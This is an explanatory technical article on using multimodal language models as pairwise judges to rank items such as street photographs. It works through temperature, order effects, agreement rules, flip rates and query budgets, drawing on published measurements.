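# Multimodal language models as pairwise judges: repeated queries, agreement rules and the number of comparisons per item

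## How a multimodal model's comparisons become a ranking

A multimodal language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, accepts images, and often sound, as well as text. Most of these models follow the design described in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026). An encoder turns a picture into a sequence of numerical vectors, a connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes picture and text together. A few recent models, including Google's Gemma-4 12B, have no encoder and feed patches of pixels almost directly to the language model. The difference matters little for ranking, because both kinds of model take two pictures and a question and return a short written answer.

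A program can use a multimodal model as a judge by sending it two street photographs, asking which place looks safer and recording the answer. After enough answers, the program can rank a whole collection. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces the method to Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment, and until recently people supplied the answers. Between 2013 and 2016, the Place Pulse 2.0 project, which Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016) present in *Deep Learning the City*, collected 370,134 answers from online volunteers to the question "Which place looks safer?", using a pool of 110,988 Google Street View images from 56 cities.

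To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a designer wants to rank 100 street photographs by how safe the streets look, from most to least safe.

### Queries, verdicts and temperature

An item is one of the things being ranked, here a photograph and in other applications a written answer or a computer-generated picture. A query is one call to the judge about one pair of items. The judge's answer, called a verdict, is the first item, the second item or, if the designer allows it, a tie.

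In *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran queries of this kind on street photographs from Chengdu and Osaka. In their prompt, they gave the model the role of an expert on urban environments, listed features of safe places (clean sidewalks, clear road signs) and dangerous ones (abandoned buildings, piled-up garbage), and asked which of two images was safer. The model could answer with the first image, the second image or "Unable to compare", and had to add a brief reason.

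Other designers don't allow a tie. In *PiD* (2026), a paper on a method for producing high-resolution images, the judge compares the quality of two pictures and the program accepts only A or B as the verdict. Every valid reply therefore produces a winner, but that winner may mean very little. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two text judges score pairs of written answers out of ten and also choose a winner from each of the same pairs. The average gap in score was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither gap was statistically significant. Both judges still picked winners, and on many questions with almost no gap in score, the winner changed when the query was repeated. When two photographs look about equally safe, a tie is probably more accurate, though it doesn't rank one above the other.

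Verdicts can change because a language model does not compute a single answer. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), as *Vision Inference Former* (2026) sets out for the standard image-and-text design, and the software then picks one token. Temperature is the setting that controls the pick. If the model gives token *i* a raw score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

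p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose that at temperature T = 1 the model answers "first" with a probability of 70% and "second" with 30%, odds of 7 to 3. Temperature T raises those odds to the power 1/T, so the model answers "first" about 84% of the time at T = 0.5 and almost always at T = 0.05. Zhang, Li and colleagues used 0.05. Chaudhari, Akula and colleagues (2025) had a model compare pictures for visual complexity in *Multimodal LLM Augmented Reasoning for Interpretable Visual Perception Analysis*, and chose 0.01 to reduce variance in the output. A low temperature makes the judge give its most likely answer almost every time, whether or not that answer is right.

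### Why designers compare instead of scoring

Scoring each photograph out of ten would take far fewer queries than comparing pairs, only 100 for 100 photographs. But each score would come from a separate query, and the judge might not apply the same standard every time. Models also tend to use only part of the scale. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, found that Gemini's scores bunched around 4 out of 5, with hardly any ones or twos.

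In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that GPT-5 could often distinguish between written answers to which it had given the same score. The model could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it scored both answers the same in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it was shown both answers and asked which was better, with ties still allowed, ties fell to 3.9%. Agreement with the reference labels also rose, mostly because there were fewer ties. Where the scores differed, the higher-scoring answer was the better one 75.2% of the time, compared with 81.1% for direct comparison. Counting each tie as half right widens the gap to 60.5% against 80.6%.

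The main evidence for images comes from *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which checked the judgements of Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, against human choices between pairs of pictures. On an image-editing test, the model agreed with people on 58.3% of pairs when it scored each picture alone and on 83.7% when it compared them. On an image-generation test, the figures were 49.1% and 60.5%. The model's judgements were also more consistent over five runs of the editing test when it compared pictures. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.58 for separate scoring and 0.71 for comparison.

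Other evidence favors scoring. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote the answer a text judge had ranked lower, adding irrelevant features such as flattery or a more assertive tone. This flipped about 35% of preferences when the judge compared answers and only 9% when it scored them. In a second test, they used pairs that were equal on the stated criterion. Depending on the judge, scoring produced ties on 85% to 93% of these pairs, while comparison did so on just 2% to 7%. The tendency of comparisons to pick a winner helped in Landesberg's data, but it is a fault when the two items do not differ in the quality that matters.

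The evidence closest to the 100 photographs is not very encouraging either. *UrbanAlign* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on Place Pulse pairs for six qualities, including safety, and calibrated its judgements against human ratings. With a single call, showing two images together instead of one at a time raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 51.9%. The gain was 16.3 percentage points when a chain of calls first described each scene and generated arguments about its features. The pairwise format alone may therefore do little to improve a model's accuracy if the model is weak at the task.

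Scores can sometimes be useful for ranking. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026), a study run by a company that sells beauty advice, four commercial models rated 102 photographs of faces that 2,513 people had already rated. The models gave higher ratings than people did and used a narrower range, but they ranked the faces in much the same order.

A designer could also show the judge many photographs at once and ask it to rank them. Chaudhari and colleagues put the practical limit for people at five to nine images, and a model can process only a limited amount in one query. Chen and colleagues found that models matched human judgement less closely when ranking batches than when comparing pairs, but they used a different measure for each task, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

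### Reliability, validity and Kendall's tau

Reliability is the degree to which repeating the procedure gives the same verdicts or ranking. Validity is the degree to which the verdicts or ranking match the truth, or the human judgement they stand for. A judge that always chose the brighter photograph would be perfectly reliable, but valid only to the extent that brighter streets look safer to people.

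Real judges can have low validity. With a forced choice and no calibration, GPT-4o matched people on 61.9% of the safety pairs in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' test, where random guessing would have matched them on about half. A sensible target is below 100%, because people disagree with one another. When the researchers split the human votes in half, the two halves agreed on 78% to 87% of pairs, depending on the quality being judged.

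Those figures describe single pairs. To compare two whole rankings, a common measure is Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall developed in 1938. It goes through every pair of items and asks whether the two rankings put that pair in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders, and neither ranking has ties, then

tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

For example, people might rank four photographs, from safest-looking down, as square, avenue, alley, underpass, while the model ranks them square, alley, underpass, avenue. Four photographs make six pairs. Both rankings put the square above the other three and the alley above the underpass, so they agree on four pairs. They disagree on the other two, which pair the avenue with the alley and with the underpass. Tau is therefore (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33. Misplacing one photograph lowers tau this much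 because the list is so short that it reverses a third of the pairs.

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0. The share of pairs in the same order, (1 + tau) / 2, is often easier to picture. A set of n items forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 photographs form 4,950. Even with a tau of 0.8, two rankings of the photographs put 495 pairs (10%) in opposite orders.

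Tau can measure reliability when computed between two rankings from separate runs of the same procedure, and validity when computed between the model's ranking and a human ranking.

### From a single query to the full order

Suppose the program picks photograph 17, a well-lit shopping street, and photograph 62, a lane behind some warehouses. It sends both to the model with the question and gets the reply "first image". It can stop there or ask again, often with the photographs swapped, because their order can change the reply.

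If the program asks about a pair more than once, it needs an agreement rule to turn the repeated verdicts into one result or none. *Step-by-step Layered Design Generation* (2025) uses a simple rule for pictures of graphic designs. The program asks twice with the order swapped, declares a winner if both verdicts name the same picture, and otherwise records a tie. For edited images, *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) examines a stricter rule that keeps a winner only when both orders agree and leaves the other pairs without one. A comparison is a pair that the program has put to the judge and settled, either by one query or by several under an agreement rule.

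The program can then work through all the pairs, draw pairs at random or choose each pair based on earlier results. Binary insertion uses earlier results to place each new photograph in a sorted list, repeatedly comparing it with the photograph in the middle of the remaining range.

Binary insertion produces a sorted list, but most other schemes produce separate results that the designer still has to combine into a ranking. Zhang, Li and colleagues counted how often the model judged each photograph the safer one and rescaled the totals to a 0–10 scale. GPT-4o was their best judge, and its scores accounted for about 40% of the variation in human scores in Chengdu and 45% in Osaka. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) ranks AI systems by the documents, web pages and videos they produce. It instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item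 a score and calculates the chance that one item beats another from the difference in their scores.

The designer thus has three things to set: the number of queries per pair, which pairs to compare, and the number of comparisons per item, meaning the comparisons in which a given item takes part. Each comparison involves two items, so n items with k comparisons apiece need nk/2 comparisons. With q queries per pair the bill is nkq/2 queries. For the 100 photographs it comes to this:

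| Comparisons per photograph | One query per pair | Two queries per pair | Three queries per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 99 (all 4,950 pairs) | 4,950 | 9,900 | 14,850 |

A modest project can afford even the bottom row. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues spent about $68 comparing 4,819 pairs of street photographs using a chain of three model roles. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so 200 photographs make 19,900 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500. Zhang, Li and colleagues had 1,000 photographs per city and compared each photograph with 40 others drawn at random. This takes 40,000 queries per model for each city, instead of about half a million.

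The number of comparisons also multiplies when the ranking is based on many separate tasks. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranks 22 language models by their answers to 750 questions. Comparing all 231 pairs of models on every question took 173,250 comparisons for one judge, and the study used five judges.

When the total number of queries is fixed, the three settings trade off against each other. For the 100 photographs, 2,000 queries can cover 2,000 different pairs once or 1,000 pairs twice. The better choice depends on how often the judge changes its verdict when a query is repeated, and on whether the verdicts it repeats are correct.

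## Chance, order and persistent error in a verdict

Suppose most people think photograph A looks safer than photograph B, and the judge answers B. The cause may be chance variation, where the judge usually answers A but happened to answer B this time. It may be an order effect, where the judge answered B because B came first in the query. Or it may be a persistent error, where the judge answers B every time, in either order, because something in the pictures misleads it. Asking again reduces chance variation, exposes an order effect only if the program swaps the photographs, and does not correct a persistent error.

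### Chance variation at temperature zero

Most chance variation comes from sampling, the random choice of each next token. Temperature controls how random this choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the same query should always get the same reply, but in practice it sometimes gets a different one.

The usual explanation is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A model's scores come from very long sums, which the chips split into parts and compute in parallel. A provider's server processes many customers' queries in batches, and the batch size can change how the chips split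 the sums. The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. But when a model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, this could happen at many points, and one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, measured how often answers vary at temperature zero. They asked two Gemini models 195 medical questions six times each, with two to five images per question in the same order every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more than one answer on 3% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so on 10%. They suspected that the provider's systems caused the variation but did not isolate a cause.

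Some models don't allow the designer to set the temperature to zero. The Anthropic models and OpenAI reasoning models in the same study did not accept a temperature setting, so the researchers left it out. With such a judge, the only way to measure how much verdicts vary is to repeat some queries.

### A simple model of the order effect

For a given pair, let the chance that the judge chooses A be

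s + b when A comes first, and

s − b when A comes second.

The chance of choosing A, averaged over the two orders, is s, and b is half the difference between the chance when A comes first and the chance when A comes second. The judge favors whichever photograph comes first if b is positive, and the second if b is negative. Both chances must lie between 0 and 1, so the size of b cannot exceed the smaller of s and 1 − s. Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Order Matters*, call a judge position-invariant if, for every pair, it is as likely to choose an item when it comes first as when it comes second, which means that b is always 0.

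If people find photograph A safer-looking, an s close to 0 is a persistent error. Any s below 0.5 is a problem, because the majority of many verdicts, half from each order, will probably favor B.

Take two residential streets that look about equally safe, with s = 0.5 and b = 0.4. The judge chooses the first photograph 90% of the time, whichever street it shows. A program that asks twice with A first has a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of getting A both times. It would record this as agreement, although the order of the photographs produced it. With B first, the program would have been just as likely to get B twice.

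If the second query reverses the order, the judge chooses A both times with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and B both times with the same probability. The two verdicts conflict in the remaining 82% of cases, which exposes the problem. The table compares this pair with one that has only chance variation and one that has a persistent error. For those two pairs, we assume that people think A looks safer.

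| Pair | Two queries, A first both times | Two queries, order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation (s = 0.7, b = 0) | A twice 49%, B twice 9%, conflict 42% | A twice 49%, B twice 9%, conflict 42% |
| Order effect (s = 0.5, b = 0.4) | A twice 81%, B twice 1%, conflict 18% | A twice 9%, B twice 9%, conflict 82% |
| Persistent error (s = 0.1, b = 0) | A twice 1%, B twice 81%, conflict 18% | A twice 1%, B twice 81%, conflict 18% |

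Two queries in the same order agree 82% of the time with either an order effect or a persistent error, so the verdicts look equally trustworthy in both cases. Reversing the order changes the result only for the order effect.

In general, two queries in opposite orders conflict with a probability of

2s(1 − s) + 2b².

The first term is the conflict rate that chance alone would produce, and the second is the increase due to order. A single conflict therefore does not prove an order effect. If b is 0 and s is 0.5, half of all reversed queries still conflict. To separate chance from order, a designer can query a sample of pairs several times in each order and compare the conflict rate within an order with the rate between orders.

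A low temperature can make an order effect harder to notice. Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge answers "first" 60% of the time whichever photograph that is, so that b is only 0.1. The odds are 3 to 2. At a temperature of 0.05, the setting Zhang, Li and colleagues used for their street photographs, the odds become 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to 1. The judge now chooses the first photograph practically every time, and b is almost 0.5. Repeated queries in one order would agree almost perfectly, and all of that agreement would rest on a slight lean towards the first position. (The calculation assumes that the verdict is a single token. A judge that reasons in writing first would behave less neatly.)

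### Measured order effects

In May 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues ran their main experiment on 18 multimodal models, testing question answering rather than pairwise judging. They gave each model the same question six times while rearranging one part of the input, such as the images, answer options or text passages. For the image test, they first removed questions that referred to an image by its position, such as "the second image", because rearranging the images could change the right answer. This removed 52 of the 70 questions in one set and 5 of the 200 in the other.

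On average, rearranging the images changed at least one of the six answers on 24% of questions. The figure was 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 13% for Claude Opus 4.7, 15% for ChatGPT 5.5 and 58% for the worst model, the small open Qwen3.5-VL 2B. A question counts in full even if only one of its six answers is different, so these figures are higher than the flip rate, which is the share of answers that differ from the most common one. That share is between one-sixth and five-sixths for each question that counts, so the average of 24% corresponds to a flip rate between 4% and 20%.

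Some of this variation comes from chance rather than order. On the 195 medical questions, the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 3% with the images in a fixed order to 10% when they were rearranged, so order seems to account for most of its changes. For Gemini 3 Flash, it rose only from 10% to 14%. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, the fixed-order figure came close to the rearranged one. Without the fixed-order figures, a designer would have attributed a good deal of chance variation to order.

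Rearranging the answer options may be the closer parallel to pairwise judging, because a judge that answers "first image" is also picking a labeled position. The average for rearranged options was 36%, ranging from 9% for ChatGPT 5.5 to 79% for the smallest Qwen model. But the parallel is loose because the options were mostly text.

Ianaro and colleagues tested pairwise judging of images. They took 100 cooking procedures, each a short sequence of photographs, and made faulty versions by inserting a picture from another recipe or changing the order of the steps. The judge, run at temperature zero, saw a correct and a faulty sequence and had to choose the more coherent one. The correct sequence came first in about half the queries. They report that judges favored the first sequence by up to 15%. This could mean that the first sequence won 65% of the time, for an average b of 0.15, or that it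 won 15 percentage points more often than the second, for an average b of 0.075. Either effect is big enough to decide many close pairs, though far smaller than the one in the example of the two residential streets.

They trace these position effects to the design of the models. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes the first item without information about the second. According to the theoretical work they cite, this gives early content extra weight as it passes through the layers. The usual method of encoding positions weakens the links between distant tokens, which tends to favor recent content instead. Which effect is stronger may depend on the model and the task, so a designer shouldn't assume that b is positive. The experiments recorded only the judges' choices and did not test this explanation directly.

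In *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) had Flan-T5-XL, an older text-only model, choose the more relevant of two documents for 1.2 million pairs, once in each order. The two orders gave different winners for 20.6% of pairs. This rate hardly varied with the distance between the documents in an initial keyword ranking. It was 22.6% for documents within five places of each other and 20.4% for those more than 20 places apart. Keyword rank is a crude measure of relevance, so this is only weak evidence that order effects extend beyond documents of similar relevance.

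Better prompts have not solved the problem so far. When Paruchuri and colleagues added a short warning about order to the prompt, the Gemini models' answers changed about as often as before. Having Gemini 3.1 Pro restate the evidence in a standard form before answering lowered the share of changed answers from 30% to 18% on medical text questions, but left it at 29% on visual mathematics problems. In a test of seven models, answers also changed with order more often than the models' stated confidence implied, by 9 to 62 percentage points. More capable models changed their answers less often (rank correlation about −0.95), but even the best model changed its answer on 13.4% of questions, averaged over all five kinds of rearrangement.

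### Reversing or randomizing the order

Prompts do not remove the order effect, so designers deal with it in the program that sends the queries. The simplest method is the rule from *Step-by-step Layered Design Generation*, which records a tie if the verdicts in the two orders conflict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues described this rule for text judges in their 2023 paper introducing MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. GenArena, which Li and colleagues built to rank image generators and editors, gives a picture a win if the judge chooses it in both orders and gives each picture half a win if the verdicts conflict.

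GenArena does not let the judge answer "tie", so a tie arises only when two forced choices conflict. Li and colleagues tested this rule on edited images. On pairs for which people had a clear preference, a judge that could answer "tie" did so nearly 40% of the time and matched people 54.9% of the time. When it had to choose, it matched them 83.9% of the time. If its other verdicts stayed the same, the judge was right on about three-quarters of the pairs it would otherwise have called ties.

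This method takes two queries per pair and requires a usable reply to both. In the study by Ianaro and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B gave no usable answer to 1,622 of 4,200 queries. If such failures occurred at random, only about 38% of pairs would get a usable answer in both orders.

The recorded tie also doesn't show whether the two pictures are equally good, the judge's choice varied by chance, or the judge chose the picture in the first position both times. A program that stores only the result loses this distinction, so both verdicts are worth storing.

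Conflicting verdicts still affect the ranking, although Li and colleagues describe the method as a filter that lets in only high-confidence verdicts. Two wins in a row count as one win, and a conflict counts as half a win for each side, which gives the same totals as counting every verdict as half a win. On average A receives s of a win, whatever the value of b, so order no longer favors either picture.

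A true filter discards pairs with conflicting verdicts. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) asked nine multimodal models to choose between images of products, houses, job candidates and hotels. They showed each model every pair in both orders, marked a pair as inconsistent if the choice changed, and then either dropped the inconsistent pairs or analyzed them separately. This takes as many queries as GenArena, but each discarded pair uses two queries and contributes nothing to the ranking.

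Discarding split verdicts also distorts the remaining data. Suppose the judge chooses photograph A over B 70% of the time, whichever is shown first. It chooses A twice with a probability of 49% and B twice with a probability of 9%, so A wins 84% of the remaining pairs (49 of every 58). A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those pairs would overestimate the gap between the two photographs. The discarded pairs are mostly close ones, which determine the order of neighbors in the ranking.

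The gain in accuracy may be small. When Paruchuri and colleagues kept only the answers that matched across two calls, 79.7% of the total, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 64.8%. This test also used question answering, so the gain for pairwise judges may be larger or smaller.

One of the image-editing procedures in *Visual Persuasion* asks again after a conflict, making up to three attempts to get the same choice in both orders. The judge has no preference between the two residential streets, but each attempt still has an 18% chance of producing agreement. Over three attempts, the program would make up to six queries and have a 45% chance of declaring a winner.

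The cheapest method is to choose the order at random and ask once. Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues use it to rank documents. For each pair the program in effect tosses a coin to decide which document comes first, sends one query and records the winner. The chance that A wins is then

½(s + b) + ½(s − b) = s.

Randomizing the order of the two items in each comparison turns the order effect into chance variation. The effect can still change a single verdict, but it averages out over many comparisons. Randomizing needs half as many queries as reversal, which presents each pair in both orders.

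From a single verdict in random order, the designer cannot tell whether the photograph or its position decided the outcome. For the two residential streets, the verdict is a coin toss that the program records as a full win, whereas a second query with the order reversed would usually have led it to record a tie. This matters most for methods such as binary insertion, in which one wrong verdict can send a photograph to the wrong part of the list.

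Random order at least reveals the average order effect without extra queries. The chance that the first photograph wins is ½ + b, so if the first photograph wins 58% of all comparisons, the average b is about 0.08. Positive and negative values of b can cancel out in this average, so a result of 50% does not rule out an order effect.

For a given number of queries, whether to judge each pair in both orders depends on the size of b. The average of two verdicts on the same pair has a variance of (s(1 − s) − b²)/2 if the orders are opposite, and s(1 − s)/2 if each order is randomized separately. When s is 0.5 and b is 0.1, these variances are 0.12 and 0.125, so there is little reason to use a query on the reversed order instead of on another pair. When b is 0.4, they are 0.045 and 0.125, and reversing the order gives a much steadier result for each pair.

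Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues found that, on a tight budget, the single random query often gave better rankings than two queries, but their two-query rule was harsher than GenArena's. The document the program names first must win in both orders, and any conflict counts as a loss for it. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.4, that document would win 9% of the time instead of 50%. Their result is therefore not direct evidence against recording conflicts as ties.

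### Errors that remain after reversal

None of these methods changes s, and s can be wrong. The main experiment by Cherep and colleagues shows how easily a picture's appearance can shift s. They took 100 images for each of their four tasks and had an image-editing model make each one more appealing, with instructions to keep the product, house, person or hotel the same. They then asked the nine models to choose between versions, showing each pair in both orders. A single round of editing raised the probability that a model chose the image, by roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Further rounds often raised it more, typically by adding warm light, plants, furnished backgrounds or, for houses, a twilight sky.

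Whether this counts as an error depends on what the ranking is for. The study's 154 participants also preferred the edited pictures, choosing the originals in only about 30% of comparisons. The models were therefore partly right if the purpose is to predict which picture people will choose, but if it is to rank the houses themselves, a sunset is irrelevant and the preference for it is a persistent error. Some of the edits, however, added patios or pools, which a buyer might reasonably pay for. Similarly, in a ranking of streets by how safe they look, a photograph taken on a sunny evening could beat one of an equally safe street under a grey sky, however often the program repeated the query.

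Cherep and colleagues also tried to remove the cause by having a model even out the lighting, backgrounds and other irrelevant features before the comparison. After three passes, the models chose more evenly between the original and edited versions, though some preference remained. Their choices also depended on order more often. This would be expected from the formula for conflicts, because as s moves towards 0.5, the chance term grows and b has more room to grow.

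A persistent error can also come from the position of the evidence within an item. In the cooking sequences of Ianaro and colleagues, the best of their specially trained judges was right 70% of the time when the out-of-place picture opened the sequence, but only 51% to 55% when it was in the middle. Swapping the two sequences does not help, because the out-of-place picture stays in the middle of its own sequence. Qwen3.6-27B's score on the same task also ranged from 49% to 83% depending on the layout of the pictures and written steps in the query, although some of the gap may reflect replies that ended without a verdict. A designer who uses one layout throughout will not see this variation, even with many repeats in both orders.

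## How often judges of text repeat their verdicts

The most detailed measurements of how often judges repeat their verdicts come from text, where the judge compares two written answers to the same question. They are relevant to photographs because a model produces its verdict in the same way whatever the pair contains, so temperature and rounding should affect both kinds of judge. The size of the effect may differ because it depends on how many pairs are close calls for the judge, and a set of street photographs may include more or fewer of those than a set of chatbot answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 text judges in *Reliability without Validity* and warn against extending their results to multimodal judging without new measurements.

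### Two ways to count changes

Some studies report the flip rate. Others report how often two runs disagree, where a run is one pass through all the pairs. Suppose that a judge gives its most common verdict on a pair with probability p. The flip rate for that pair is 1 − p. Two runs disagree if one gives the common verdict and the other does not, which happens with a probability of

2p(1 − p).

A flip rate of 10% therefore means that two runs disagree 18% of the time, and a flip rate of 50% means they disagree 50% of the time. The disagreement rate is nearly double the flip rate when flips are rare and equal to it when both verdicts are equally likely. The formula assumes two possible verdicts. If the judge can also answer "tie", two runs can give different uncommon verdicts, so the formula gives a minimum.

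The formula works for a single pair but not for an average over many pairs. Suppose the judge picks at random on one pair in five and never changes its verdict on the rest. The average flip rate is then 10%, and two runs disagree on 10% of pairs, whereas applying the formula to the average gives 18%. Applying the formula to each pair and then averaging the results gives the correct rate.

### Fifty trials on each of 29 pairs

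Abel Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* has the most repeats per pair. Yagubyan took 29 questions on subjects such as coding, math and writing, and paired an answer by GPT-4o-mini with one by GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, with ties allowed. The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini and 13.6% overall. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so a typical collection of pairs might produce fewer flips.

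The paper says that roughly one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun. But one in seven is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, and two runs disagree more often than that. Converting the published flip rates pair by pair gives at least 18% for both judges. (Putting the 13.6% average straight into the formula would give 23.5%, which is too high.)

A few pairs account for most of the instability. The median flip rate was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 11 of the 29 pairs, while the eight pairs with flip rates above 20% produced 76% of its flips. GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on 14 pairs, and its eight least stable pairs produced 78% of its flips. Because so few pairs produced most of the flips, the average flip rates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals from about 8% to about 20%.

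The two judges gave inconsistent verdicts on mostly different pairs, which suggests that the instability did not depend only on how evenly matched the answers were. Only two pairs were among the eight least stable for both judges, about as many as expected by chance. On one math question, GPT-4o-mini departed from its most common verdict 23 times out of 50, while GPT-4.1-mini never did. In this small sample, a designer could not have used one judge to find the pairs on which the other would be inconsistent.

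The judges' most common verdicts also differed on 7 of the 29 pairs. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because each wording had only 20 trials.

### Order effects in the 50 trials

Yagubyan randomized the order of the two answers from one trial to the next, so the flips can include order effects as well as chance. In the notation of the previous section, s is the chance of choosing answer A averaged over both orders, and b is half the difference between the orders. Two queries in random order disagree with a probability of 2s(1 − s). Two queries in the same order disagree less often, with an average probability of

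2s(1 − s) − 2b².

The published flip rates combine the two orders, so there is no way to tell how much of the 13.6% comes from order.

The paper's test for order effects is also ambiguous. GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict was "A" on 21 of the 29 pairs, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the answer shown first. But "A" is also the paper's label for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, and Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have preferred its own model's writing. If the published counts refer to position, the flip rates of zero mean that a judge chose the same position 50 times in a row even though the answers were shown in random order. That seems unlikely on so many pairs, so the label probably refers to the answer.

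### Ten runs at temperature zero

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested more capable judges and kept the order of the answers fixed. Ten language models answered 500 prompts from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2, two standard collections of user requests. The judges compared each answer with a fixed reference answer, which came first. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each judged the same answers ten times at temperature zero, though Sonnet 4.6 did not finish AlpacaEval. Ayyagari's "flip rate" is the share of run pairs that disagree, which is the two-run figure here.

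Two runs of Gemini disagreed on 4.9% of Arena-Hard pairs and 5.3% of AlpacaEval pairs. The corresponding disagreement rates were 5.2% and 9.7% for Sonnet 4.5, and 0.13% and 0.24% for Haiku. Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 3.6% on Arena-Hard.

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard pairs. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time, which makes the overall disagreement rate 4.9% (12.5% × 39.6%). If ten verdicts split 9 to 1, two runs disagree 20% of the time. The figure is 47% for a 7 to 3 split and 56% for an even split. The average was near 40% because about half of the pairs with mixed verdicts split 7 to 3 or closer. Based on these splits, Gemini's flip rate, as this report defines it, is about 3.4%.

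The other judges' runs disagreed at a similar rate, 34% to 40%, on the pairs they judged inconsistently. The judges differed mainly in how many such pairs they had. Both the disagreement rate and the number of inconsistent pairs depend on the number of runs, since more runs reveal more of the rare changes in verdict.

One explanation for this pattern is that verdicts change mostly when the judge's probabilities are nearly even. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides direct evidence from a judge that outputs the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes through one test set, about 3% of its yes-or-no verdicts changed at least once, and the average probability for each of these was between 0.4 and 0.6.

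Haiku's near-perfect record may partly depend on how it was tested. Norman and colleagues also ran Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero, on answers from MT-Bench, and 3.9% of its verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same pair. This implies that two runs disagreed on roughly 6% to 8% of pairs, at least 40 times the rate that Ayyagari found on Arena-Hard. Norman and colleagues had disabled caching, in which a system returns a stored reply instead of computing a new one. Ayyagari had not, and says that this could have made the measured rates too low. The two studies also used different answers and prompts, so caching is only one possible cause.

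### Why the top ranks survived

Although Gemini changed many individual verdicts, all ten of its runs produced the same top model, the same top three and the same top five. This is because each model's place depends on its win rate over hundreds of verdicts. If two runs disagree on a pair with probability D, the variance of that verdict from run to run (counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0) is D/2. With D at 4.9% and 500 prompts, the standard deviation of a win rate is

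√(0.0247 / 500) ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 percentage points. A model that leads the next by several points is very unlikely to lose its place on a rerun.

Models with nearly equal win rates can easily swap ranks between runs. Two Llama models had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval. By the same calculation, the difference between two win rates over 805 prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. A gap of 0.3 points should therefore reverse in a little over a third of runs, and with Gemini it reversed in four of ten.

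Even a steady judge's ranking can change when the gaps between models are small. Haiku's top five on Arena-Hard differed in at least 36% of run pairs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place, and a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them. Sonnet 4.5, which changed its verdicts far more often, had a different top three in at least 51% of run pairs. But all four judges kept the same top model in every run.

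### The part played by the prompts

Rerunning a judge shows how much the ranking varies when the prompts stay the same. A different set of 500 prompts would also have changed the win rates somewhat, even if the judge were consistent. For a model that wins half its comparisons, the standard deviation from both sources together is √(0.25 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. Gemini's inconsistency accounts for about a tenth of that variance (0.0247 out of 0.25), and the choice of prompts accounts for the rest.

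Ayyagari measured the effect on the rankings by resampling 20,000 times. Each time, a program drew prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, picked one of the ten runs for each prompt and recalculated the win rates. Ayyagari treated two neighboring models as statistically unresolved if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the recalculations.

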